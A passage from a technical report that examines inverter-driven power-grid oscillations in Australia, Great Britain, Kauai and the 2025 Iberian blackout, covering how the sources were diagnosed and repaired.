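Neighbouring farms were also harmful only under some conditions. AEMO reports that farms 1 and 2 improved the damping when they had strong sunlight. The improvement was probably small, because the grid's impedance looked the same from farm 3 whether farms 1 and 2 were in strong sunlight or offline. A farm could therefore be harmless at noon and contribute to the oscillation under cloud. Engineers cannot describe a farm's role without stating the operating conditions of that farm and its neighbours.

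The repair is the strongest evidence that farm 3 was responsible for the oscillation. The companies changed how its inverters controlled the direct-current voltage, introducing the new settings in stages. When AEMO repeated the scan, the farm's own 17 Hz mode had disappeared, and the combined system was well damped even with all three farms in low sunlight. Field measurements also improved, and in 2025 AEMO reported that the new controls were still working as expected.

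The field results matter more than the agreement between the scan and the simulations, because the scan and the simulations used the same manufacturers' models. A manufacturer had also developed the fix before AEMO and NREL published their scan, so the scan explains why the fix worked but did not predict that it would.

As in the 7 to 8 Hz case, the repair does not prove that farm 3 was the only cause. Farahani and colleagues also tested a limit on the number of inverters online, as well as synchronous condensers and grid-forming inverters, which were meant to strengthen the grid at the plant. If AEMO had stopped the oscillation with either of these last two, people might have blamed the weak grid instead. Changing farm 1 might also have made the damping positive, but AEMO describes control changes only at farm 3. Farms 1 and 2 presumably still have their own 17 Hz modes, which could matter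 again if the surrounding grid changes.

The wording matters in practice. Shah and colleagues noted in 2022 that a plant's owner wants to know the plant's role so that it is not unfairly penalised. There is good evidence that Farm 3 was the most effective place to make the repair. Saying that it "caused the oscillation" is reasonable shorthand, provided readers understand that the grid and the neighbouring farms also helped determine whether the oscillation died away.

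The study does not show that a mismatch between manufacturers was involved. Two SMA engineers co-wrote the 2026 paper. Their involvement suggests that SMA supplied the inverters at the plant it describes. AEMO's study does not name the inverter manufacturers at any of the three farms.

### Why the short-circuit ratio missed the problem

The short-circuit ratio covers only 50 Hz, but farms 1 and 2 raised the impedance that farm 3 faced at 73 Hz, the waveform frequency of the 23 Hz mode. AEMO does not publish the farms' ratios, but suppose that farm 3 had a ratio of 5 and that its neighbours tripled the grid's impedance near 73 Hz compared with a simple grid of the same strength. Near that frequency, farm 3 would behave as if its ratio were about 1.7, below the limit from step one, even though the grid would still look strong at 50 Hz. Shah, Lu and Modi (2024) therefore warn in *A Step-by-step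 Approach for Analyzing Systemwide IBR Oscillations using Impedance Scans* that the ratio can overestimate grid strength.

The ratio also doesn't account for a farm's controls. Each of these farms could be stable in strong sunlight and unstable in low sunlight at the same ratio. Planners who tested only full output would have missed the instability, even if they had estimated the grid's strength correctly.

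### What the black-box models allowed and prevented

AEMO already had the manufacturers' black-box models, so no company had to reveal its control code for the scans. The scans identified the most important farm and the conditions under which it was dangerous, and AEMO could later use the same method to check the repair.

The models were less useful for finding the faulty part of the controller, which was harder to identify because recordings of direct-current voltage were missing. AEMO still needed the manufacturer to change the code.

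The models also made the work slow. Scanning one farm alone took two to four hours for each operating condition, and scanning the full network took two to four days. Many of the models could not start from a saved state, so the engineers had to simulate about 15 seconds of settling time before testing each frequency. AEMO estimates that saved states would cut a network scan to between 8 and 12 hours.

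This limits how many combinations engineers can check. AEMO originally suspected five solar farms. Studying one of them while the other four are each in strong sunlight, in low sunlight or offline gives 81 combinations. At two to four days each, running the scans one after another would take five to eleven months, or about four to six weeks with saved states. Running several at once would shorten this further, but considering different line outages would multiply the number of cases.

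One way to speed up the work is to build simpler models from the scans. In *Spatial Characterization of Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Black-Box IBR Models*, Javaid, Covarrubias Maureira and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden control code makes it harder for engineers to predict how severe an oscillation will be and how far it will spread. They estimated models from the frequency responses of black-box plants, combined them with a model of the network, and reproduced the actual oscillations without the original code. But a model built only from strong-sunlight scans would have missed the 17 Hz mode at farm 3.

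## Great Britain, 2019 to 2023

On 9 August 2019, an oscillation at the Hornsea One offshore wind farm contributed to a power cut that affected about 1.1 million customers in Great Britain, whereas the largest swings in West Murray cut off none. The energy company Ørsted was still building the farm, 120 kilometres off the Yorkshire coast.

At 16:52, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line in Hertfordshire. Breakers disconnected the line within 0.08 seconds, as they should, and it reconnected automatically 20 seconds later. But within about a second of the strike, Hornsea's output had fallen from 799 MW to 62 MW, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station had shut down, and many small generators on local networks had disconnected. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops below 50 Hz. At 48.8 Hz, relays start cutting off customers to protect the rest of the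 system.

The table lists the losses in order, using figures from National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). National Grid ESO was the system operator until NESO replaced it in 2024.

| What disconnected | Loss (MW) | Running total (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small generators whose relays react to a jump in the voltage wave | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea One | 737 | 887 |
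| Little Barford, steam turbine | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small generators whose relays react to a fast fall in frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
| Little Barford, first gas turbine, about a minute later | 210 | 1,691 |
| *Relays cut off customers* | | |
| Little Barford, second gas turbine | 187 | 1,878 |

On these figures, Hornsea accounts for 44 percent of the generation lost before the relays cut off customers. In its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the energy regulator Ofgem counted a higher loss by that point, at least 1,990 MW, mainly because it included more small generators that tripped at 49 Hz. That lowers Hornsea's share to 37 percent.

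Hornsea's loss of output was probably necessary for the power cut but not sufficient. The operator was holding reserve for a sudden loss of 1,000 MW. Even after 1,481 MW had been lost, the frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz and began to recover. It dropped to 48.8 Hz only after the first gas turbine tripped. Without Hornsea, the losses in the table up to and including that turbine would come to 954 MW. They would probably have been smaller, since a slower fall in frequency would have tripped fewer small generators. Little Barford's failure was unrelated to the oscillation. Its steam turbine shut down because three speed sensors gave conflicting readings, and steam pressure then rose too high for the gas turbines to continue.

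Power was back within 45 minutes, but rail disruption lasted longer. Some commuter trains had shut down automatically when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and more than 20 needed a technician to restart them.

### How Hornsea's voltage control failed

Ørsted's own account appears in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). The farm first responded correctly, supplying reactive power to raise the voltage. It then absorbed more than 300 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, supplied it again, and then absorbed about 560. The sequence took little more than a fifth of a second, or roughly two cycles at 9 Hz.

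In the last swing, the voltage on the cables that collect the turbines' power fell from 34 kilovolts to 20. At that voltage, a turbine needs 70 percent more current to deliver the same power. Overcurrent protection therefore shut down every turbine in two of the farm's three sections.

Ten minutes before the strike, the grid voltage changed by 2 percent, and the farm's reactive power swung and then settled. Cheng and colleagues put the frequency of these swings at 9 Hz. Ørsted noticed this warning sign only during its investigation.

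It is not obvious why the first oscillation died away and the second grew. As long as the swings are small, the damping of a mode does not depend on the size of the disturbance that sets it off, but a larger disturbance can push controllers into a different way of operating. Ørsted reports that the farm cut its active power in response to the voltage dip, which changed the balance of reactive power inside the farm. This may have removed the little damping the mode had.

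The grid weakness was largely in the wind farm's own network. One transformer and one offshore circuit at Hornsea were out of service, which National Grid ESO lists as a contributing factor. The disturbance came from lightning striking a line far from Hornsea's connection point. The turbines were running on the manufacturer's standard settings. In these conditions, their controllers reacted wrongly to changes in voltage, and a resonance below 50 Hz had too little damping.

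Ørsted at first suspected the dynamic reactive compensators, equipment on land that adjusts reactive power, but later concluded that they had worked as designed. On 10 August it updated the turbines' control software to improve their response on a weak grid. It did not say which settings the update changed.

No second power station took part in the oscillation, so this was one plant reacting with the grid. But Ofgem places the instability between the farm's onshore control system and the controllers of the individual turbines. These sit at opposite ends of a long cable network, and each can change the voltage that the other measures, so two sets of controllers may have worked against each other inside a single plant with a single operator. Neither Ofgem nor Ørsted blames a mismatch between manufacturers.

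### What the connection tests had covered

Ørsted and National Grid ESO held 14 meetings about the farm's compliance between March 2017 and April 2019. Ørsted submitted simulations of how the farm would control voltage and ride through faults, and National Grid ESO found them satisfactory.

The physical tests covered much less. According to the National Grid ESO appendices, engineers carried out the voltage tests on the onshore compensators on 15 January 2019, at 20 percent of capacity. The first group of turbines did not connect to the grid until 1 February, so those tests could not have revealed a problem between the compensators and the turbines. Engineers later tested the farm's response to changes in frequency at 70 percent of capacity, and one of these tests took place on the day of the power cut. They had still not tested voltage control at full capacity or checked the simulation models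 against measurements. Hornsea was exporting power under an interim approval, which the rules allowed.

Ørsted also had some evidence that the voltage control needed work. Ofgem found that Ørsted and its manufacturer had modelled the farm before 9 August and seen performance problems at the full 1,200 MW. They had planned the software update for 13 August, four days after the power cut, and had not discussed the problems with National Grid ESO. But the simulations had not predicted problems at 799 MW, or a shutdown even at full output.

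Ofgem found no evidence that National Grid ESO had broken its obligations, but it criticised a process in which the operator relied heavily on Hornsea to certify itself, despite the complexity of the connection. The operator also had a limited understanding of how the wind farm's onshore and offshore controls affected each other. It then let the farm reconnect before anyone had fully established the root cause.

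Hornsea's owner accepted that the wind farm had failed to meet requirements to stay connected through a fault and to damp swings in its voltage control. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund for energy consumers, and Ofgem made no formal legal finding. Ofgem told National Grid ESO to review how it tests and models new connections, especially complex ones, and to report on progress by April 2020.

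### Scotland, 2021 and 2023

On 24 August 2021, the voltage in the north of Scotland oscillated at about 8 Hz in two episodes of 20 to 25 seconds, about half an hour apart. Zhou (2024), in *System Oscillation Experience in the GB System*, reports swings of up to 35 kilovolts either side of normal on the 400-kilovolt network, or almost 9 percent. The effects reached central Scotland. The worst swings at the Bannerton solar farm in Australia were about as large in relative terms, but they were on a local network, while the Scottish swings were on the main transmission system.

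In a recording published by NESO, the swings emerge slowly, continue briefly and then die away. Cheng and colleagues report that the oscillations eased after operators brought some conventional power stations back online. That would be consistent with a weak grid being a cause, but it doesn't show which plant or plants were responsible.

In June and July 2023, oscillations of 5 to 9 Hz, again mostly at about 8 Hz, returned on five days. They tripped generators, an interconnector, a high-voltage direct-current link and, in one case, a transmission circuit. No customers lost power.

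One of the generators was at Torness, a nuclear power station in south-east Scotland. According to EDF Energy's *R2 Unplanned Trip Following Grid Disturbance*, alarms began there at 03:29 on 12 June. The voltage fell, and protection then shut down a turbine generator while the grid was oscillating at about 8 Hz. *Oscillation Events in the Great Britain Power System* (Kawal, 2026) shows a recording of an oscillation at 02:29 Universal Time, which is 03:29 British Summer Time.

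While the cause was still unknown, operators tried to make another event less likely. They kept the Scottish grid as strong as they could, avoided planned switching when demand was low, and ran more spinning plant at those times. From 3 July to 14 August they also held extra reserve to cover a loss of up to 1,800 MW. Meanwhile, investigators collected recordings from across the network and worked with equipment owners to model how the equipment behaved.

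By mid-July they had identified one asset as the main contributor. Its owner changed the controller settings and brought the equipment back into service in stages. Zhou reported in March 2024 that no undamped oscillation had occurred since. As in Australia, the repair shows that changing this asset was enough to stop the oscillations, but it doesn't show that the asset was the only cause. Zhou calls it the asset that "contributed most", so others may also have contributed.

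The public still does not know what the asset was. NESO says confidentiality rules prevent it from naming any of the parties. Without knowing whether the asset was a wind farm, a direct-current link or something else, outsiders cannot tell whether it reacted mainly with the network or with other controllers, or whether a mismatch between manufacturers was involved. In the Hornsea case, Ofgem used its legal powers to investigate a power cut that affected over a million customers, and published its findings. The oscillations in Scotland did not cause a power cut, and these details have not been made public.

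The cause of the 2021 episodes is even less certain. Their frequency and region were similar to those of the 2023 oscillations, which suggests a link, but no published account establishes one. Kawal lists control interactions, badly tuned controllers and problems with phase-locked loops as causes of the British events from 2021 to 2023, without matching causes to dates. *Reassessing Great Britain's Clean Power 2030 Pathway* (Stephens and Walwyn, October 2026) cites a 2024 lecture in which the engineer Janusz Bialek described both sets of oscillations as unexplained. That seems right for 2021 but is too strong for 2023, for which there is an explanation, though only in outline and not in a form that anyone outside the investigation can check.

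It is also unclear how much grid strength contributed. Zhou reports that the operator found no link between the 2023 oscillations and short-circuit levels, the amount of spinning plant, high winds or any type of generation. This seems at odds with how the 2021 event ended. Five days of events may be too few to reveal a pattern, particularly if the main asset's settings were poor enough to cause oscillations under many conditions. The finding is good evidence that low grid strength was not the sole cause, but weaker evidence that grid strength made no difference.

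### Why measurements alone may not find the source

An oscillation spreads through the whole network, so every plant's voltage and power swing at the same frequency. A plant may have the largest swings because it is on the weakest part of the grid, or trip because it has the most sensitive protection. The trip at Torness is therefore not evidence that Torness caused the oscillation.

NESO has studied trilateration as a way to find where an oscillation began. The method estimates the source's position from the times at which the disturbance reaches different recorders. It depends on accurate clocks and is likely to work best when an oscillation starts abruptly. The 2021 oscillation built up gradually, so it had no clear arrival time.

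The main alternative is to trace the energy of the oscillation. Analysts measure the swings in power, frequency and voltage at many points and calculate which way that energy flows along each line. Following this dissipating energy flow upstream should lead to the plant that feeds the oscillation. NESO notes that system operators have used the method for several years on grids dominated by spinning generators, but considers its use on inverters an open question.

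The energy calculation can identify the wrong source. *Defence Lines Against Power Electronic Induced Oscillations* (2026), a presentation from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, includes a case in which inverters cause an oscillation but the calculation identifies the spinning generators as the source. The calculation measures how fast a device loses energy, whereas stability depends on how fast the oscillation decays. The two agree only if the analyst counts the right kind of energy, which depends on the type of oscillation. For example, mechanical losses damp the twisting of a generator's shaft, while electrical resistance damps a resonance between coils and capacitors. Researchers have proposed at least three versions of the method adapted to inverters.

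If operators had a full mathematical model of the grid, they could avoid this problem by calculating each plant's share in a mode directly. Chaudhuri (2024), in *IBR-driven Sub-synchronous Oscillation (SSO)*, explains that this works for spinning generators, whose models have a standard structure. For black-box inverter models, Chaudhuri's team instead adds small disturbances to a simulated plant and estimates a simple model from its response. The estimates were good at two of the three operating conditions tested but inaccurate at the third. For grid-following inverters, the simpler simulations that planners often use generally show more damping than full EMT simulations, and the gap is widest on weak grids.

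*Application of Dissipating Energy Functions for Tracking and Mitigation of Sub-Synchronous Oscillations* (Henderson, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) describes an oscillation that affected central and southern Scotland for a decade. Explaining it took two kinds of evidence. Energy tracing identified the equipment involved. Recorders that captured the full waveform then showed that the three phases were unbalanced and that one phase of a device was saturating, meaning that it had reached a limit and no longer responded in proportion.

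Engineers disconnected that device in a live test, and the oscillation stopped. That alone would not have been conclusive, as Miller warns, but the engineers then repaired and reconnected the device, and it no longer took part in the oscillation. The companies solved the problem in March 2026 after agreeing to work together without assigning fault. Henderson and colleagues do not give a frequency or connect this oscillation with the 8 Hz events, which were centred further north in 2021, so this case does not complete the account of those events.

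### Changes to testing and monitoring

Before these changes, engineers checked new connections for oscillations under only a few future network conditions, according to NESO's *Automated Identification of Sub-Synchronous Oscillations (SSO) Events*. After the 2023 investigation, the operator published guidance on the studies developers should carry out. Developers simulate a step change, inject small signals, scan the plant across a range of frequencies and calculate its modes to show that oscillations die away quickly enough. The voltage tests at Hornsea had not established this with the turbines running.

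NESO's new study requirements may be excessive. *An examination of pre-connection sub-synchronous oscillation study requirements in GB* points out that they include no screening stage to identify the plants that need detailed work, and that they cover a very wide range of operating conditions and frequencies. ERCOT in Texas begins with a quick check of the network's layout, which is easier when the known danger is a series capacitor. It is harder to say what a quick check should look for in Scotland, where the operator found no link between the oscillations and any particular grid condition.

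The operator has also been working on the shortage of detailed models. Zhou describes a proposed rule that would require owners of existing plants to supply EMT models, and a portal where companies could run studies without seeing one another's confidential data. Such a portal could ease the problem SMA's engineers faced in Australia.

Monitoring has expanded as well. Zhou lists real-time alarms for particular frequencies. In January 2025 the Scottish network company SP Energy Networks asked for £236,000 to detect oscillations more widely, in its *Extension of Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (SSO) Detection Capabilities* (2025). NESO is spending a further £500,000 on an early-warning system due in September 2027, according to its *Early Signs of Oscillations*.

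Kawal found that faint, intermittent oscillations sometimes came before the large ones, which might make early warning possible. In summer 2023 the faint ones lasted for minutes or hours. They were hard to distinguish from noise on a chart of voltage over time but showed up in a frequency analysis. Kawal trained a neural network to sort recordings into normal operation, early signs and full oscillation. It classified 87 percent of the early signs correctly and made no mistakes with the other two groups. A test with as few as 23 examples of early signs could produce those percentages, and Kawal says the method needs more data. It also remains to be shown how often faint oscillations fade without a large one following, which will determine how many false alarms a control room would get.

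## Kauai, 2021

Engineers published the recordings of the 2021 oscillation on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, many of the control settings and the results of the repair, whereas the Scottish investigators never named the equipment behind the 2023 oscillations. After the repair, the power station whose failure had started the Kauai oscillation failed again, which tested the repair on the real grid.

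Kauai has about 73,000 residents and no cable to any other grid. Its peak demand is about 82 MW, roughly a tenth of what Hornsea One was producing before it failed. In sunny hours, inverters often supply up to 90 percent of the island's power. The network has no series capacitors, which rules out the mechanism behind the Texas events, and it is small enough for engineers to model all of it in detail. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) believe *Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua'i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations* is the first report of inverters making an entire transmission system oscillate at a frequency below its operating frequency.

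### The oscillation

At 5:30 a.m. on 21 November 2021, an oil-fired generator failed while producing 26.1 MW, about 60 percent of the island's load. The sun had not risen, but batteries were online at four solar plants. The table's figures come from *Field Verification of Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Power Plant Performance for Transmission System Reliability* (Hoke, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

| Plant | Rating | Control | Output before and after | Short-circuit ratio before and after | Part in the oscillation |
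| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 MW | Grid-following | 1.8 to 6 MW | 4.3 to 3.2 | Source |
| 2 | 20 MW | Grid-following | 2 to 9 MW | 3.4 to 2.6 | Source |
| 3 | 6 MW | Grid-following | 0 to 6 MW | 6.2 to 5.8 | Negligible |
| 4 | 13 MW | Grid-forming | 1.8 to 10 MW | 4.4 to 2.9 | Negligible |

The batteries began responding within about 50 milliseconds and stopped the fall in frequency within 1.5 seconds, at about 59.3 Hz. A conventional generator typically takes at least half a second to start responding and several seconds to finish. Hoke and colleagues therefore think that a system of this size without inverters would probably have blacked out.

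But as the batteries responded, frequency, voltage and power across the island began to swing 18 to 20 times a second. The swings lasted about a minute and died away as the frequency returned to its normal range. Hoke and colleagues do not explain why the damping recovered then. Many inverters ignore small frequency errors, so the response that sustained the oscillation may have stopped once the frequency was near 60 Hz.

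A relay also cut off 1.7 MW of customers. The utility, Kauai Island Utility Cooperative (KIUC), considers this a malfunction, because the frequency never stayed below the relay's 59.2 Hz setting for more than a few milliseconds. Without the oscillation, the frequency would probably not have fallen below 59.2 Hz.

### Finding the source

KIUC investigated with the plants' owner and NREL, the laboratory that had worked with AEMO in Australia. The recordings showed that plants 1 and 2 had the largest swings and moved together, while plants 3 and 4 moved the opposite way. The engineers then used the energy-tracing method described earlier, calculating for each plant:

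W = ∫ (ΔP dΔθ + ΔQ d(ln ΔV))

ΔP and ΔQ are the swings in active and reactive power, and Δθ and ΔV are the swings in voltage angle and magnitude. A positive W means the plant adds energy to the oscillation. The first term is positive if a plant exports more power whenever the frequency is high, which is the opposite of what it should do to damp the oscillation.

Plants 1 and 2 fed large amounts of energy into the oscillation. Plants 3 and 4 exchanged very little, so the grid-forming plant neither drove the oscillation nor noticeably damped it. Energy tracing was unproven on inverters, so the team checked the result with a second method, based on power at frequencies just above and below 60 Hz. This method gave the same answer for plants 1, 2 and 4, but the team could not apply it to plant 3, where no recorder had captured the waveform.

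The team then rebuilt the event in simulation. KIUC's existing planning model showed no oscillation at 18 to 20 Hz, so they converted it into an EMT model of the whole island. They used the manufacturer's black-box models for plants 1 and 2 and generic models for plants 3 and 4, tuned to match the recordings. The new model reproduced the oscillation, including which plants moved together and which fed it.

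The engineers had tuned this model to the event and could not confirm every setting in use that morning, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. A laboratory test provides better evidence. The team applied Kauai's settings to a real inverter and plant controller of the same make and model as those at plants 1 and 2, then connected them to a real-time simulation of Maui's grid. An 18 Hz oscillation appeared even with that grid in its strongest configuration, so the problem with this equipment and these settings was not specific to Kauai's grid.

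Plants 1 and 2 have the same owner and use the same inverters with similar settings. Because the plants oscillated together, a model of one inverter on a simple grid was enough to reproduce the oscillation. This suggests that the oscillation came from one controller design interacting with a weakened grid, rather than from different manufacturers' controllers interacting with each other.

### Why a fast response made things worse

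KIUC required its inverter plants to respond to a change in frequency within 50 milliseconds. *With Inverters, an Island Adapts to Changing Physics of Power Grids* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that the utility based its operating requirements on experience with its own grid, where it had never seen an oscillation like this one. A 50-millisecond response is very fast for a fall in frequency that lasts more than a second, but it takes up a whole cycle of a 20 Hz oscillation.

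Frequency support became harmful because of its timing. *Dynamic droop specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) adjusts a grid-following model to reproduce the Kauai oscillation. In that model, the inverter's power response at about 19 Hz is half a cycle (about 26 milliseconds) late, so it adds to the swing.

The strength of the response mattered too. Each plant used droop control, which here links active power to frequency, not reactive power to voltage. Plants 1 and 2 had a droop constant of 3 percent, so a 3 percent fall in frequency (1.8 Hz) would call for a power increase equal to the plant's full rating. They also had a high PLL gain, which Dong and colleagues say the plants needed to meet the 50-millisecond rule. KIUC's engineering manager, Kruse (2022), listed fast droop response as a cause of oscillations in steady operation as well.

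Dong, Hoke and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilize High-IBR Power Systems with Grid-Forming Inverters*, used the single-inverter model to separate these causes. The inverter began to oscillate when its short-circuit ratio fell from 3.4 to 2.6. Any one of four changes stopped the oscillation: a shorter delay in measuring frequency, a droop constant of 4 percent, a PLL gain one-fifth lower, or a return to the original grid strength. It would be misleading, then, to name a single cause.

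### Two new settings and one conversion

The 2023 analysis tested about 40 controller settings in the EMT model and proposed two alternative fixes at plants 1 and 2. One was to raise the droop constant from 3 to 4 percent, which weakens the response by a quarter. At 59.3 Hz, a plant would then add 29 percent of its rating instead of 39. The other was to cut the PLL gain from 0.15 to 0.10.

In simulation, each change made the oscillation die away, although a trace of it remained. Plants 1 and 2 could still meet the 50-millisecond rule with the lower PLL gain, which suggests that the original gain was higher than necessary. In the laboratory, the team tested both changes on seven versions of the Maui grid, and each worked in five. In one very weak version, a generator trip still caused significant oscillations, and in the weakest, the system collapsed.

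KIUC had already raised the droop constant by remote command shortly after the event, before anyone had built a model that showed the oscillation. It acted on the general knowledge that aggressive droop settings often cause instability, and accepted that the change would weaken frequency support.

The longer-term change was to convert plant 1 to grid-forming control between March and August 2022. KIUC and the plant's owner had planned the conversion before the oscillation so that the plant could power nearby customers when the main grid was unavailable.

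In simulations, converting any one of plants 1, 2 and 3 to grid-forming control stopped the oscillation, with either of two common methods. The result for plant 3 is the most informative because that plant was not a source of the oscillation. Converting it left the controls of both sources unchanged but made the voltage around them less sensitive to their current. Adding spinning generators instead of converting a plant stopped the oscillation in only two of the four cases that Dong and colleagues presented in 2024.

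### The same generator fails again

On 2 April 2023, the oil-fired generator tripped again while producing 26.2 MW, almost exactly as much as before, but no significant oscillation followed. Hoke and colleagues call the comparison strong experimental evidence that converting one plant solved the problem.

The event is good evidence that the island had become more stable, but several other conditions had changed. KIUC's *Scope and Experiences with high penetration IBR* puts the island's load at about 64 MW, so the generator had been supplying 41 percent of it, compared with 60 percent in 2021. A 9.8 MW diesel generator was also running. KIUC says both the droop change and grid-forming control helped. Hoke and colleagues describe the droop change as temporary but do not say whether it was still in force. The conversion had also removed one of the two original sources, so the event cannot show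 how much of the improvement came from a stronger grid.

The laboratory comparison is better controlled because engineers applied the same fault to the same inverter in grid-following and grid-forming modes. The 18 Hz oscillation appeared after the fault only in grid-following mode.

In the second trip, the frequency fell further than in 2021, to about 59.1 Hz, and relays cut off 1.3 MW of customer load. Everyday frequency control improved after the conversion. Dong and colleagues report that the frequency was within 0.01 Hz of its target 60 percent of the time in 2022, up from 34 percent in 2021, though other changes on the island may have contributed.

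### What grid-forming control did not fix

A grid-forming plant has since caused an oscillation on Kauai. *Analysis of 1 Hz Oscillations Induced by Grid-Forming Plant* (2025) traces it to the plant that uses droop-based grid-forming control, which on Kauai is plant 1. The cause was probably the slower plant controller rather than the grid-forming control inside the inverters, and retuning the plant controller stopped the oscillation in simulation. Converting inverters to grid-forming control does not remove the delays in the plant controller.

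Hoke and colleagues also mention a small, brief oscillation between plants 1 and 4, which may be the same event. The two plants have inverters from different manufacturers and very different control methods, so a mismatch is conceivable. However, the 2025 analysis identifies one plant's controller as the cause.

Faults have been a bigger practical problem. A grid-forming inverter acts to hold up the voltage during a fault, which makes it harder to keep its current within safe limits. On 18 April 2023, inverters at plant 1 dropped out during a fault, and the plant then failed to switch smoothly to powering local customers. In January 2024, an incorrect protection setting let a fault continue until all the generation on the island had tripped. Plant 1 disconnected earlier than KIUC's rules allow, while plant 4, the older grid-forming plant, stayed connected as required. The owner of plant 1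 has since fixed the early disconnection.

Plant 1 performed much better in July 2024, when a brush fire threatened the lines to the west of the island. KIUC deliberately cut off the area, and the plant kept a hospital and an evacuation centre supplied with power overnight. The first attempt to reconnect the area failed and briefly interrupted the power supply. KIUC has since corrected the settings and now tests reconnection every month.

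### Strong grids and other grid-forming inverters

Grid-forming inverters can also become unstable where grid-following ones work well. *Stability Analysis of Grid-Following and Grid-Forming Converters Connected to Generators* (Casiraghi, Barresi and Grillo, 2026) modelled a group of converters connected to one spinning generator and varied the short-circuit ratio from 1.5 to 3.5.

| Converters' power relative to the generator | Grid-following | Grid-forming |
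| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | Always stable | Always unstable |
| Equal | Unstable below a ratio of 2.2 | Stable below a ratio of 2.4 |
| One and a half times | Always unstable | Always stable |

The reason is that a grid-forming inverter and a generator both try to set the voltage. The power flowing between them depends on the difference in their voltage angles divided by the reactance between them. If that reactance is 0.5 in units scaled to the inverter's rating, a one-degree difference moves about 3.5 percent of the rated power. At 0.1, it moves about 17 percent. A small timing error therefore causes a large swing in power when the two are electrically close. In the model, the resulting oscillation was at 10 Hz.

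These limits depend heavily on the inverter's design and settings. In *Hybrid Voltage-Current Control of Grid-Forming and Grid-Following Inverters* (2026), a different simulated grid-forming inverter began to oscillate at about 11 Hz and became unstable only when the ratio rose to roughly 7. Plant 4 on Kauai, which is half the size of the oil-fired generator, had a ratio of 4.4 before the 2021 trip, yet KIUC has kept it in grid-forming mode since 2019. Strong grids are a risk for these inverters, but careful tuning can evidently manage it.

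Grid-forming inverters also have to be tuned differently. A higher droop constant helped the grid-following plants on Kauai because it made them change their power less for a given change in frequency. A grid-forming inverter instead changes its frequency in response to its power, so a higher constant makes it react more. *Grid Forming Control Tuning for a Hybrid Inverter-Based Resource Power Plant* finds that a large droop constant can make such an inverter lose stability, so Kauai's first repair could make a grid-forming plant less stable.

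Several grid-forming inverters can also fail together after passing separate tests. *Decentralized Impedance Specifications for Grid-Connected Converters* (Stojanović, Cvetanović and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two. In a simplified version of its test, each converter contributes a number at every frequency, and stability is guaranteed if the total stays above −1. A converter that contributes −0.6 passes alone, but two of them total −1.2, so stability is no longer guaranteed. The paper proposes giving each converter a share of the margin in proportion to its rated power. This lets manufacturers work independently, but it can reject combinations that would have been stable.

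KIUC plans to add two grid-forming batteries of 35 and 43 MW, pending final approvals. Together with plants 1 and 4, they would have more capacity than the island's peak demand. In simulations, the island's grid was stable with all four existing plants in grid-forming mode, but the simulations used generic versions of the controls. KIUC is also converting an old steam turbine into a synchronous condenser, and it wants to see better performance during faults before it switches plant 2 to grid-forming mode.

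## Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Kauai's utility accepted a known drawback when it weakened its inverters' frequency response to stop an oscillation. Operators in Spain made a similar trade-off on 28 April 2025. To counter two oscillations, they switched in transmission lines and cut exports, and both measures raised the voltage. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power half an hour after the first oscillation began.

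More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

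Both oscillations had died away by 12:22, ten minutes before the voltage began its final rise, so they did not cause the blackout directly. By contrast, an oscillation did bring the system down in the 1996 blackout in western North America. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.25 Hz swing on the lines between Oregon and California that grew from 25 to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds.

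### The two oscillations

The figures below come from a Spanish government committee's *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*; *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid; and a study by Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren at Comillas University.

| | 12:03 to 12:08 | 12:19 to 12:22 |
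| --- | --- | --- |
| Main frequency | 0.63 Hz | 0.2 Hz |
| Swing in grid frequency | 0.07 Hz | 0.2 Hz |
| Largest voltage swing on the 400-kilovolt grid | 30 kV | 28 kV |
| Swing in power exchanged with the rest of Europe | 470 MW | 1,480 MW |
| Panel's classification | Forced, converter-driven | Natural mode between regions |

The 0.2 Hz oscillation was already familiar to European operators. Generators at opposite ends of the continental grid speed up and slow down against each other, and the motion normally dies away. Red Eléctrica put the oscillation's damping at a healthy 20 percent at noon. It fell to 5 percent when the 0.63 Hz oscillation appeared, and Maio's *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* puts it below zero at around 12:19. The panel found that some large generators lacked power system stabilisers, controls that damp such swings, and that the existing stabilisers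 provided too little damping.

Red Eléctrica (2026) says the 0.63 Hz oscillation "possibly" set off the 0.2 Hz one. In its recordings, the later episode began at 0.6 Hz before the 0.2 Hz oscillation became dominant, and NREL found both frequencies in both episodes. But a steady 0.6 Hz oscillation would not normally excite a mode at a third of that frequency, so a causal link would need some further step, such as a change in how the plants were running.

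### A solar plant in Badajoz

The panel classified the 0.63 Hz oscillation as forced, meaning that a persistent source drove it, and traced it to converters in one area of southern Spain. Red Eléctrica had been more specific in June 2025, pointing to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz, near the Portuguese border, that was producing about 250 MW at the time. The other plant at the same connection and those at nearby substations did not oscillate. The short-circuit ratio and voltage at the connection were acceptable, so Red Eléctrica thought a fault in the plant's internal controls was likely.

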